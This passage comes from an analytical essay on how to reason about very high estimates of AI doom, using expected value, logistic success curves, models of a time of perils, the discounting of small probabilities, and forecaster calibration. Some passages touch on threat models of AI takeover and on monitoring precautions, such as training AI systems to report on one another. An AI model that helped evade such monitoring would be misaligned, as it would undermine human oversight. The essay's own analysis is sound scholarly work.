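A fatalist can argue more strongly from overdetermination than from the 99 percent figure. An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are each enough to bring it about. A prisoner facing a firing squad, for example, gains nothing if one rifle jams. Some pessimists think humanity is in a similar position because alignment is unsolved, companies are careless, countries are rivals, and any one of these problems could be fatal. If they are right, solving just one would change almost nothing.

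The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose humanity faces four independent dangers, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying it. The total risk is then 99.99 percent. Removing one danger lowers it to 99.9 percent, removing a second lowers it to 99, removing a third lowers it to 90, and removing the last lowers it to zero. The first removal reduces the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the fourth reduces it by 90 points. People who see the situation this way have good reason to be unmoved by progress on any single problem, but they should also think that solving all four would be worth a great deal.

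The calculation also assumes that the dangers are independent, which is doubtful. A civilisation competent enough to make its AI companies careful would probably be better at alignment and diplomacy too. Suppose humanity has a 2 percent chance of becoming that competent, and would then have a 90 percent chance of overcoming each danger. It would overcome all four about 66 percent of the time, which adds roughly 1.3 percentage points to a chance of survival that was 0.01 percent under independence. To keep the probability of catastrophe near 99.99 percent, a pessimist must be almost sure that humanity will not become this competent, and a long list of separate dangers gives no support for that.

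Dangers can also share a cause that people could remove. Every way superintelligence might kill everyone depends on somebody building it, so an effective ban would prevent them all. Prominent arguments for doom allow that catastrophe could be prevented. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* bases its conclusion on the assumption that no breakthrough in alignment research or global coordination comes first. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, lists among its key points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

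A fatalist will answer that superintelligence will also be built no matter who stops. If one company stops, another will take its place, and if one country signs a treaty, its rival will go ahead. Even a treaty that everyone signed might lapse. Cappelen and colleagues note that accidents ended the development of airships and held back nuclear power, but that no such accident has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years. A ban that merely postponed superintelligence would change p(doom) only if people used the time to solve alignment or find some other protection.

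The point about rivals is a strong argument against expecting much from one company's restraint. It is weaker against an agreement that binds every company, because no rival would then be free to take the place of one that stopped. Whether governments could enforce such an agreement depends largely on what it takes to build superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. If so, governments could watch nearly everyone capable of building superintelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread described the opposite case, in which a training run costing less than $50 million and a few published papers would be enough to reach human-level AI, with superintelligence soon after. The commenter thought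 that no policy might then be sufficient. Someone who believes this, and also that nobody can align superintelligence, has an argument for lock-in that does not rest on a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

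## What a small remaining chance is worth

On Clara's figures, a campaigner who made a treaty one in a million more likely would lower p(doom) by 0.9 in a million. To decide whether that is worth five years of work, an engineer has to compare it with what a catastrophe would destroy, and with what else those five years could achieve. Economists and philosophers usually make such comparisons with expected value, the average of a choice's possible results weighted by their probabilities. For work that might prevent doom, it is

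expected value = difference made × value at stake − cost

The work is worth doing if the result is above zero, so it breaks even when

difference made = cost ÷ value at stake

Neither line contains p(doom). A high estimate makes the work less worthwhile only if the work would also make less difference or less value is at stake.

### Counting in lives

Just after receiving a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety, and he then founded an institute to bring other mathematicians into the field. His colleague Timothy Gowers joined its advisory panel, though he was unsure how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, that would surely be worth doing, because it would save over eight million lives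 in expectation.

The figure of eight million expected lives is 0.001 times a world population of about 8.3 billion. Here the 0.1 percent means a tenth of a percentage point, so the answer is the same at any level of risk. Going from 99 to 98.9 percent saves as many expected lives as going from 10 to 9.9. If the mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of the existing risk, they would save 8.2 million expected lives at 99 percent and only 830,000 at 10 percent. On either reading they will most likely save nobody, because the eight million is an average over a large chance of changing nothing and a very small chance of saving everyone.

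We can work out the engineer's break-even point in the same units. Suppose the engineer would otherwise have stayed in the well-paid job and given away $35,000 a year. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2026) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that its most cost-effective programme, vitamin A supplementation, saves a life for about $3,500. Five years of donations would save 50 lives, so the campaign must save 50 lives in expectation to break even. Dividing 50 by 8.3 billion gives a break-even point of about 6 in a billion. Clara's campaigner is far above that, at 0.9 in a million, or about 7,500 expected lives.

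An engineer who believes doom is inevitable expects the campaign to do nothing to prevent it, so its only expected effect is the loss of 50 lives. At a p(doom) of 99 percent, the campaign's expected benefit could be larger or smaller than that loss, depending on how much one person's effort can still change.

### The logistic success curve

Many people who write about AI risk assume that effort achieves less when survival is very unlikely. They think of effort as adding to the log odds of survival, and then convert the log odds back into a probability. If p is the chance of survival and x is its log odds, using natural logarithms, then

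x = ln(p / (1 − p))

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the logistic function. Its graph is an S-shaped curve, flat near 0 and 100 percent and steep in the middle. Howes (2021) applies the same pair of formulas to extinction risk in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*.

The slope of the curve shows how much probability a small addition to the log odds buys. Differentiating p gives

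dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = p(1 − p)

The last step works because 1 − p equals e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x)). The slope is 0.25 when the chance of survival is 50 percent, 0.0475 at 5 percent and 0.0099 at 1 percent. A very small increase in x therefore raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at 1 percent.

A larger effort that adds one bit doubles the odds of survival. If the chance of survival is 1 percent, the odds are 1 to 99. Doubling them gives 2 to 99, or 2 chances in 101.

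| Chance of survival | After doubling the odds | Gain in points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 81 million |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 375 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.4 billion |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 393 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 41 million |

An effort that doubles the odds of survival adds about 17 times less to its probability at 1 percent than at 50 percent. The ratio is lower than 25, the approximate ratio of the curve's slopes at those two points, because the curve gets steeper above 1 percent and flatter above 50. Even so, doubling the odds from 1 percent saves an expected 81 million lives, about twice as many as doubling them from 99 percent. Someone who thinks AI is almost certainly safe therefore has less to gain from this effort than someone who thinks it is almost certainly fatal.

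When the chance of survival is below 1 percent, the gain from doubling the odds of survival is almost proportional to that chance. Yampolskiy's estimate of the probability of catastrophe has been quoted as both 99.99 and 99.999999 percent. Doubling the odds of survival would save about 830,000 expected lives on the first figure and 83 on the second.

When the chance of survival is low, each doubling of the odds also makes the next one more valuable. Starting from 1 percent, seven doublings raise the chance to 2, 4, 7.5, 14, 24, 39 and then 56 percent. The last doubling adds 17 percentage points, although it takes no more effort than the first, which adds one. A government that could manage all seven should not judge the programme by the small gain from the first.

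### Does effort really add log odds?

The rules of probability require that evidence adds log odds, but no such rule covers effort. Anyone who uses the curve therefore needs a reason to think that effort also adds log odds.

One reason comes from imagining a threshold. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some level that nobody knows. A pessimist thinks the level is probably very high, an optimist thinks it is probably low, and both spread their uncertainty around their best guess in the shape of a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. The chance that research of quality q is good enough is then

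p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q − m)/s))

where m is the best guess and s is the width of the uncertainty. The log odds are (q − m)/s, so each unit of quality adds 1/s to them however large m is. A pessimist and an optimist with equally wide uncertainty can therefore agree on how many bits a result in alignment research is worth, even if one of them puts doom at 99 percent and the other at 20.

The argument depends on the shape of the distribution. With an ordinary bell curve, a push that raises the chance of survival from 50 to 66.7 percent would raise a 1 percent chance to 2.9 percent, compared with 1.98 percent under the logistic curve. With a distribution that gives more weight to extreme thresholds, the same push could raise it much less than under the logistic curve. Nobody has the data to settle which shape is right.

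The curve assumes that effort can improve the odds of survival, which a fatalist disputes, so it does not describe everyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent. Anna, the fatalist, puts survival at 1 percent no matter how much effort people make. Ben thinks there is a 90 percent chance that doom is unavoidable, so his estimate of survival can never exceed 10 percent. Doubling the odds seven times would raise survival from 1 percent to 56 percent on the curve. If the odds doubled seven times only in the cases where Ben thinks doom is avoidable, his overall estimate would reach just 9.3 percent.

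Under a different assumption, the same work reduces risk more by a pessimist's estimate than by an optimist's. Suppose researchers build a monitoring tool that would stop one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Someone who puts the risk at 99 percent should then expect it to fall by 9.9 percentage points, and someone who puts it at 10 percent should expect it to fall by one. This is right if each possible catastrophe has a single cause that the tool either catches or misses. For people who think catastrophe has several causes, each sufficient on its own, a fixed shift in log odds is probably a more accurate model.

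Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, accepts the curve but disagrees with the pessimists about humanity's place on it. In 2023 he wrote that "we aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". He gave humanity more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He argued that AI systems of roughly human level might be easy to align, and that simple precautions, such as training some systems to report on others, might work well. Safe systems could then outnumber dangerous ones and help contain them. He expected society to handle all this badly, but compared its efforts to a bed net full of holes, which can still keep out a mosquito. He added that most successful human projects, including the eradication of smallpox, looked chaotic up close.

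At 10 percent the slope is 0.09, about nine times what it is at 1 percent, so Karnofsky has much more reason than a near-certain pessimist to value small improvements. He thinks the belief that only a miracle can save humanity leads people to neglect ordinary work, such as explaining the danger to regulators. He was optimistic partly because reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, played a small role in how companies trained AI in 2023. He guessed that its role would grow and that this would make things worse. It has since become a large part of training, which weakens the first step of his argument, though his point about flawed precautions doesn't depend on that step.

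### How much future there is to save

Gowers's figure of eight million includes only people alive today. Many more people may live in later centuries if humanity survives, so some philosophers conclude that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that high estimates of risk undermine this conclusion.

He starts from what he calls the Simple Model. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity enjoys the first century's value with probability 1 − r, the second's with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The sum of this series is the expected value of the future:

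V = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1 percent. This is because people who face a great danger every century are unlikely to last long, so there is little future to lose.

Suppose an action lowers the risk by d in this century only. If humanity survives the century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again, which together are worth v/r. The action is therefore worth dv/r, which is smaller when r is larger. If the action instead removes a fraction f of the current risk, then d is fr and the action is worth fv, whatever the level of risk. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent. Thorstad found that the value stays small at high risk even under more generous assumptions about the future. If the value of each century rose by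 equal steps, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth half of this century's value at a risk of 20 percent, and 50 times this century's value at 0.2 percent.

Thorstad's point becomes extreme at r = 0.99, where the whole future is worth about a hundredth of a century. Cutting this century's risk from 99 to 98 percent is then worth 0.01v/0.99, or roughly one year of human existence, compared with 0.01v/0.02, or fifty years, for cutting it from 2 to 1 percent at r = 0.02.

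But few people who put p(doom) at 99 percent mean that humanity will face a 99 percent risk in every century. They are usually thinking of one event, the arrival of superintelligence, which will either go well or end everything. Thorstad has a model for this too, based on the hypothesis that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. If the perilous period lasts a single century, his formula simplifies to

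value of the action = d × (v + V_safe)

where V_safe is the value of the future after the danger has passed. The level of risk has dropped out. Cutting doom from 99 to 98 percent is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 2 to 1, because each adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching the same future. If the later risk is 0.1 percent a century, that point is worth ten centuries.

The conclusion depends heavily on the danger ending soon. If the risk were also 99 percent in a second century, the value of the same one-point cut would fall from ten centuries to about eleven years. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The one whose danger lasts a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, while the one whose danger lasts a year should try to make the remaining days happy.

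Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so quickly. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will be even more powerful. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to justify expecting a large drop in risk, and notes that colonies on other planets would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence. *Time of perils* (2022) also quotes Carl Shulman, who is more hopeful and expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.

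Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils by managing the other dangers. This argument matters most for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe near 99 percent, and its strength depends on how humanity survives. If people align a superintelligence, it may protect them from later dangers. If they survive because of a treaty, somebody could still build superintelligence later. A treaty with a 10 percent chance of collapsing each decade would have about a two in three chance of lasting forty years, roughly as long as the average person alive today can expect to live. If its collapse meant doom, Gowers's figure would fall by about a third. The value of later centuries would almost vanish, because the treaty would have less than one chance in 30,000 of lasting a thousand years.

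### Is 1 percent small enough to ignore?

Some philosophers would disregard very small chances, however much is at stake. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very improbable possibilities as impossible. Otherwise, he thinks, betting on a series of long shots can leave them poor and close to death for no good reason. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, he calls this rule Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 to solve the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a gamble with infinite expected winnings.

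A 1 percent chance of survival is almost certainly too large to dismiss under this rule. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, thinks that any sensible threshold must be below one in a hundred. He also gives a counterexample to the simplest version of the rule. Someone draws a whole number at random from −1 up to some very large number, and pays you that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result is so unlikely that anyone following the rule would ignore it, and so would ignore the whole game.

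Lewis suggests in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people should not dismiss risks of one in a million or more as too small to act on. Safety engineers routinely deal with such risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still have a second engine that can bring them down safely, and before every take-off pilots brief on what to do if one fails. Any single briefing almost certainly prevents nothing, but passengers would be alarmed to hear that their pilot had skipped it.

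Small risks also add up. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of causing serious injury. Doing so every day for fifty years raises the chance to about one in seven. A rule that ignored the risk of each crossing would ignore the risk of the whole habit, so Lewis counts a risk if it reaches one in a million under some reasonable way of dividing it up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* draws a narrower lesson from such cases. People wear seat belts to reduce a risk that is substantial over a lifetime, but that does not mean they should make any sacrifice for a single one-in-a-million chance of a huge reward.

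That objection has some force for a lone campaigner, whose break-even point of 6 in a billion is far below Lewis's threshold. If the campaigner would actually raise the chance of survival by one in ten million, the campaign has the higher expected value, at 830 lives to 50, but a rule that ignores chances below one in a million would rule it out. The objection doesn't apply to a government that could raise the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent.

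The choice of rule also affects whether it matters how high p(doom) is. Tarsney describes a version called tail discounting, which ignores the very best and very worst outcomes up to some small total probability, such as 0.01 percent. At a p(doom) of 99 percent, survival makes up the best 1 percent of outcomes, so nearly all of it still counts, as does any small increase in its probability. At 99.999999 percent, the rule ignores survival entirely. A person with that estimate who follows this rule should act as if doom were inevitable, unless some action could raise the chance of survival above 0.01 percent. They would pass the decision test for functional fatalism while believing that the outcome is still open.

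Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that ignoring tiny chances leads to worse problems than acting on them. *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* presents one of his arguments as a series of small steps, each accepting a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for saving vastly more lives. Each step seems to be an improvement. If each multiplies the chance by 0.999999, the chance falls to 1 percent after about 4.6 million steps, and further steps can make it as small as anyone likes. Someone who accepts every step but rejects the final gamble must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson adds that ignoring chances below a fixed threshold makes decisions absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability.

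The same problem can arise for a government that puts the chance of catastrophe near 99 percent. Suppose it always chooses to save 1,000 people for certain over raising humanity's chance of survival by one in a million, and would also give up one in a million of that chance to save 1,000 people. After 10,000 such trades, it has saved 10 million people and used up the entire 1 percent chance of survival, which was worth 83 million expected lives. Tarsney proves a more general result. If outcomes can always get better or worse, then always choosing some sure improvement over a small enough shift in probability leads to circular preferences. He still thinks reasonable people may differ in how much weight they give to small chances.

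A more practical reason for caution is that nobody can measure such small differences. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, which can be a good reason to treat that probability as zero. A campaigner who claims to raise the chance of survival by 6 in a billion can't rule out that the true effect is zero, or slightly negative because the campaign provokes a backlash. The formula is more useful when people can give some account of how the work would succeed and how often similar efforts have succeeded.

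### When other work is worth more

A pessimist who accepts all of this may still have something better to do. Tarsney cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, for example from 4 to 3 percent. Counting only people alive today, that is about $1,200 per expected life saved. Now suppose a foundation has a much higher p(doom) but thinks the same spending would raise the log odds of human survival by the same amount.

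| p(doom) before spending | Gain in survival | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.0 points | $1,200 |
| 95% | 1.6 points | $740 |
| 99% | 0.34 points | $3,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.035 points | $35,000 |

At 95 percent, the foundation should fund work on AI safety ahead of vitamin A, which saves a life for about $3,500. At 99 percent the two save equally many lives per dollar, and at 99.9 percent vitamin A saves ten times as many. Todd's estimate is a guess from 2017 about extinction risks in general, so the exact break-even point means little. But the table shows that a small-sounding move from 99 to 99.9 percent can reverse a decision without anyone becoming a fatalist.

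The comparison still undervalues AI safety if the catastrophe is close. Suppose the foundation expects it in ten years. A child who would otherwise have lived another 60 years then gains only about 10 from the vitamins, because the catastrophe will probably kill them. Preventing the catastrophe might give the average person alive at the time another 30 years. On these assumptions, if the probability of catastrophe is 99 percent, the vitamins cost about $330 for each year of life and AI safety about $120, so the foundation should choose AI safety. At 99.9 percent, the figures are about $350 and $1,150, so it should choose the vitamins. Counting future generations would favour AI safety again, by a large factor if survival led to lasting safety and by a much smaller one if the danger returned every century.

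A near deadline also changes which alternatives are attractive. Work with distant benefits, such as training doctors who will qualify in twelve years, loses most of its value, while relieving pain this year or caring for a dying parent loses almost none. An engineer who has no plausible way to influence a treaty or a laboratory may reasonably choose this more immediate work if the probability of catastrophe is 99 percent, and might choose it at 50 percent too. A minister who could help negotiate the treaty would be weighing the same alternatives against a much larger effect on the risk.

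## How often people are right when they are 99 percent sure

A foundation that puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 99 percent and one that puts it at 99.9 percent may reasonably fund different work, but only if people can tell 99 percent from 99.9, or even from 90. Psychologists have studied whether people can do this since the 1970s, using questions whose answers could be checked.

### Measuring calibration

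Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To measure it, a researcher collects many forecasts, waits for the outcomes and groups the forecasts by stated probability. If it rained on 70 of the 100 days to which a forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at 70 percent. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that someone who gives every event the average frequency of its kind will be well calibrated, even if they can't tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

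Forecasts made with 99 percent confidence are hard to check because few of them are wrong even when the forecaster is overconfident. Someone who is right 99 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of getting two or fewer of 100 forecasts wrong. Someone who is right only 97 percent of the time makes three times as many errors, but still has about a 42 percent chance of getting two or fewer wrong. It takes roughly 500 forecasts to tell these two people apart with about a 5 percent chance of error either way.

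Researchers also give forecasters overall scores, such as the logarithmic score. It is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, where f is the forecast probability. In this form a lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.69. The table gives the score at higher levels of confidence. Its second column shows how many correct forecasts in a row an overconfident forecaster, meaning one who is right less often than they state, would have less than a 5 percent chance of making.

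| Stated confidence | Correct forecasts in a row | Score when right | Score when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 95% | 59 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 299 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who says 99 percent instead of 95 improves the score by 0.04 when right and worsens it by 1.61 when wrong, so the higher figure improves the average score only for people who are right more than 97.5 percent of the time. A wrong forecast at 100 percent gets an infinite penalty, which Tetlock and colleagues describe as "a loss of all credibility for eternity". They counted forecasts of 100 percent as 99 to keep their averages finite. Their main measure was the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, which gives a milder penalty for a wrong forecast, 0.98 at 99 percent and 1 at 100 percent.

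### A million to one

The best-known test of extreme confidence is *Knowing with Certainty*, by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977). In its second experiment, 66 people were given 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they chose which cause they thought killed more Americans and then gave the odds that they were right. Odds have no upper limit, so people could express as much certainty as they felt.

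| Odds given | Confidence implied | Answers that were right | Odds that would have fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 90% | 9 to 1 |

People were right more often when they gave higher odds, so their feeling of certainty carried some information. But when they gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong once in ten answers, not once in a million. Their average logarithmic score on those answers works out to about 1.38, twice as bad as the 0.69 they would have got by saying 50 percent every time.

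The participants may not have understood odds, so the researchers began Experiment 3 with a lecture of about 20 minutes on probability, odds and what it means to be well calibrated. People who heard the lecture gave extreme odds less often, but they were still wrong far too often when they did.

People may also have written down large numbers without meaning them. Experiment 4 used general-knowledge questions and ended with an offer to bet. For every answer to which a participant had given odds of 50 to 1 or more, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, then put it back. The participant would pay a dollar for each wrong answer and receive a dollar for each red chip. The game was fair or favorable for anyone whose odds were accurate, but a player who was wrong on one in ten of these answers would lose about 8 cents per answer. Most people agreed to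 play, and nearly all of them stood to lose money.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein thought that people piece together many of their answers from fragments of memory and inference, then treat them as things they simply remember. If so, a conclusion reached in several steps can feel as certain as a fact looked up in a book. Quiz questions may exaggerate the problem, though. A question writer can choose comparisons that mislead nearly everyone, such as one between a rare cause of death that newspapers cover heavily and a more common one, so the error rate partly reflects the choice of questions.

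### Bridge experts and betting markets

Some people's extreme confidence is justified. In bridge, one side bids for the right to play the hand by promising to win a certain number of tricks. In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), Gideon Keren asked players, after the bidding but before the play, to estimate the probability that the side would win at least that many. The experts' estimates matched the results closely, even at the top of the scale, while the amateurs were overconfident. Moore, Swift and colleagues cite Keren in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017) when they list bridge players among the overconfident, but only the amateurs were.

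Very high and very low prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on news events, were also well calibrated in an analysis of 7,661 resolved yes-or-no markets, with data from April 2026. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and sells for 99 cents implies a probability of about 99 percent. The average Brier score was 0.025 a day before a market resolved and 0.042 thirty days before. However, only about 2,000 of the markets had enough price history for the comparison over time, and many outcomes are almost certain a day ahead. The analysis also grouped together all prices from 95 to 100 percent, so it can't show whether a price of 99 cents is more trustworthy than one of 96.

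An expert bridge player has estimated the chances of thousands of hands and learned the result of each within minutes. People who bet on Polymarket lose money when they are wrong, usually within weeks. Moore and colleagues found that similar conditions help ordinary volunteers. Over three years, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. An hour of training halved the overconfidence for the following year, and training and teamwork together reduced it to 1 point. Even these volunteers were most overconfident on the forecasts they were surest about.

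### Political events that experts called certain

The political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study had no training in probabilities, little incentive to be accurate and no prompt feedback. Over about 20 years, the study gathered 82,361 estimates from 284 people. According to David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15 percent of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* says that about 27 percent of "sure things" failed to happen. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events to which experts gave a 90 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time.

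The answer scale explains a little of this. *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the study, reports that experts rated each of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. An expert who was 96 percent sure had to choose between 9 and 10, so some of the "certain" forecasts were really forecasts of 95 percent or a little more. Such rounding could account for a failure rate of up to 5 percent, far below 27 percent.

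Tetlock found that the way experts think predicted their accuracy better than their experience or specialty did. He called people who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who draw on many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes were better calibrated and changed their minds more readily. After a surprise, they moved their estimates 59 percent as far as the rules of probability required, while hedgehogs moved theirs only 19 percent as far. If someone is 99 percent sure of a belief, evidence that is ten times likelier if the belief is false should lower their confidence to about 91 percent, but someone who moves only a fifth of that distance will still be about 97 percent sure.

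### Forecasts over decades

Most estimates of p(doom) concern events years or decades away, and there are few records of how accurate such long-range forecasts are. Rethink Priorities studied 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record their predictions, and only 1,369 of them looked more than five years ahead. The further ahead people forecast, the more they overestimated how often events would happen. Rethink Priorities fitted a simple correction to the more active users' forecasts, which lowers a 99 percent forecast over more than five years to about 74 percent. It advises against relying on the formula, which fitted new data poorly, but the direction of the forecasters' error was consistent.

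Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* found a similar pattern in the forecasting site's first 48 resolved questions, where users were well calibrated on unlikely events but too confident about likely ones. This is plausibly because forecasters overlook some of the many ways a likely event can fail to happen, while an unlikely event usually has only a few ways to happen.

Whether this counts against a 99 percent p(doom) depends on which outcome can happen in more ways. Someone who thinks doom requires a chain of events, each of which could go differently, should suspect that they have missed some ways to survive. Yudkowsky and others who are nearly certain of doom think that survival requires many things to go right and that doom happens by default. On that view, the usual mistake would be to overlook ways humanity could fail, so the hobbyists' record is no reason to lower the estimate.

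Specialists can have some skill at long-range forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, over periods of up to 25 years. Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but on nuclear weapons the specialists clearly beat both non-specialists and a formula based on how often such events actually occurred. On borders they did no better than non-specialists. The study was small, with 13 forecasters in the first round and 34 in the second. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round very small chances down to zero, and 65 percent of all answers were zero, so the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance 25 years ahead.

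Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a study of past long-range forecasts but found the results hard to learn from, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to score.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

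In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most forecasters expected, but AI reached 94 percent by September. He also gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when this would happen was about 2054. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had in effect been 93 percent sure that it would not do so by the end of 2027, which earns a logarithmic score of 2.66 if the solution holds up.

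Forecasters looking only a year ahead came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 points too low. Many of the errors Todd describes arose because progress had sped up in 2024 and forecasters doubted that the faster pace would last. A dozen missed benchmarks may therefore reflect a single mistake about the trend, which makes them weaker evidence about forecasters' general skill than a dozen unrelated misses.

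These results are direct evidence about how soon someone might build superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about what it would do. The person who thinks there is a 99 percent chance of doom if superintelligence arrives, and a 60 percent chance that it arrives, has an overall estimate of 59 percent. If Todd's findings persuade them to raise the chance of arrival to 90 percent, their overall estimate rises to 89 percent. The findings don't directly change the 99 percent figure, because no benchmark tests whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, though faster progress could raise it by leaving less time for alignment research. Todd also found that forecasters had been right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far, so even a correct forecast of what AI can do may be a poor guide to its effects on the world.

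The misses weaken one argument against the pessimists. Superforecasters put the probability of AI-caused extinction this century at 0.38 percent, but they were among the people who most underestimated AI. To the extent that they based their estimate on an expectation of slow progress, it deserves less trust. This doesn't make an estimate of 99 percent any more likely to be right.

### An event that nobody would be left to score

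A one-off event, even an ordinary one, is little evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock discussed a meeting where Barack Obama's advisers estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. Their answers ran from about 35 to 95 percent. Bin Laden was there, so the adviser who said 95 percent gets a much better score than the one who said 35. But the adviser who said 35 percent may have read the evidence correctly, and only a long series of similar judgements could show which adviser was better calibrated.

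Nobody can compile a record of both hits and misses for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record a hit. If someone gives a 99 percent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2040, people will be around in 2041 to score the forecast only if it was wrong. Every extinction forecast that anyone scores will therefore be a miss, even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated, so a list of failed forecasts can't show how reliable such forecasts are.

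Predictions of lesser disasters are a fairer test, because such disasters would leave people alive to check the predictions. The Atlantic essay by Epstein opens with Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who insisted in 1968 that it was too late to prevent catastrophe from overpopulation. He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve within a decade, and he supported this confident claim with simple arithmetic about population and food. Famine on that scale didn't come. One failure can't establish how often such claims fail, but this one counts for more than a failed prediction of extinction, because people would have been alive to check Ehrlich's prediction even if he had been right.

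People who estimate p(doom) lack the advantages of bridge experts, because they can't practise on earlier superintelligences and won't get quick feedback. They are more like Tetlock's experts, or the people who gave odds of a million to one on causes of death. Yampolskiy tries to claim a firmer basis by comparing lasting control over superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can be nearly certain that no such machine will work because the laws that forbid it have survived centuries of experiments, but nobody has yet tested a law about controlling superintelligence. People who give very low estimates lack practice too. A forecaster who puts extinction at 0.38 percent is 99.62 percent sure that it won't happen, and 15 percent of the events that Tetlock's experts considered nearly impossible did happen.

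Parts of a p(doom) can still be scored. Clara's 99 percent rests mostly on her forecast that governments have only a 1 percent chance of signing a treaty against superintelligence. If she attached a date to that forecast, people could check it, and she could make similar forecasts about other agreements to see how often governments sign ones she thought unlikely. Tetlock's experts also made this kind of judgement badly. If governments signed 15 percent of the treaties to which she gave a 1 percent chance, and this treaty were as likely to be signed as the others, her p(doom) would be about 86 percent.

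## Whether near-certainty about AI doom survives doubt about the argument

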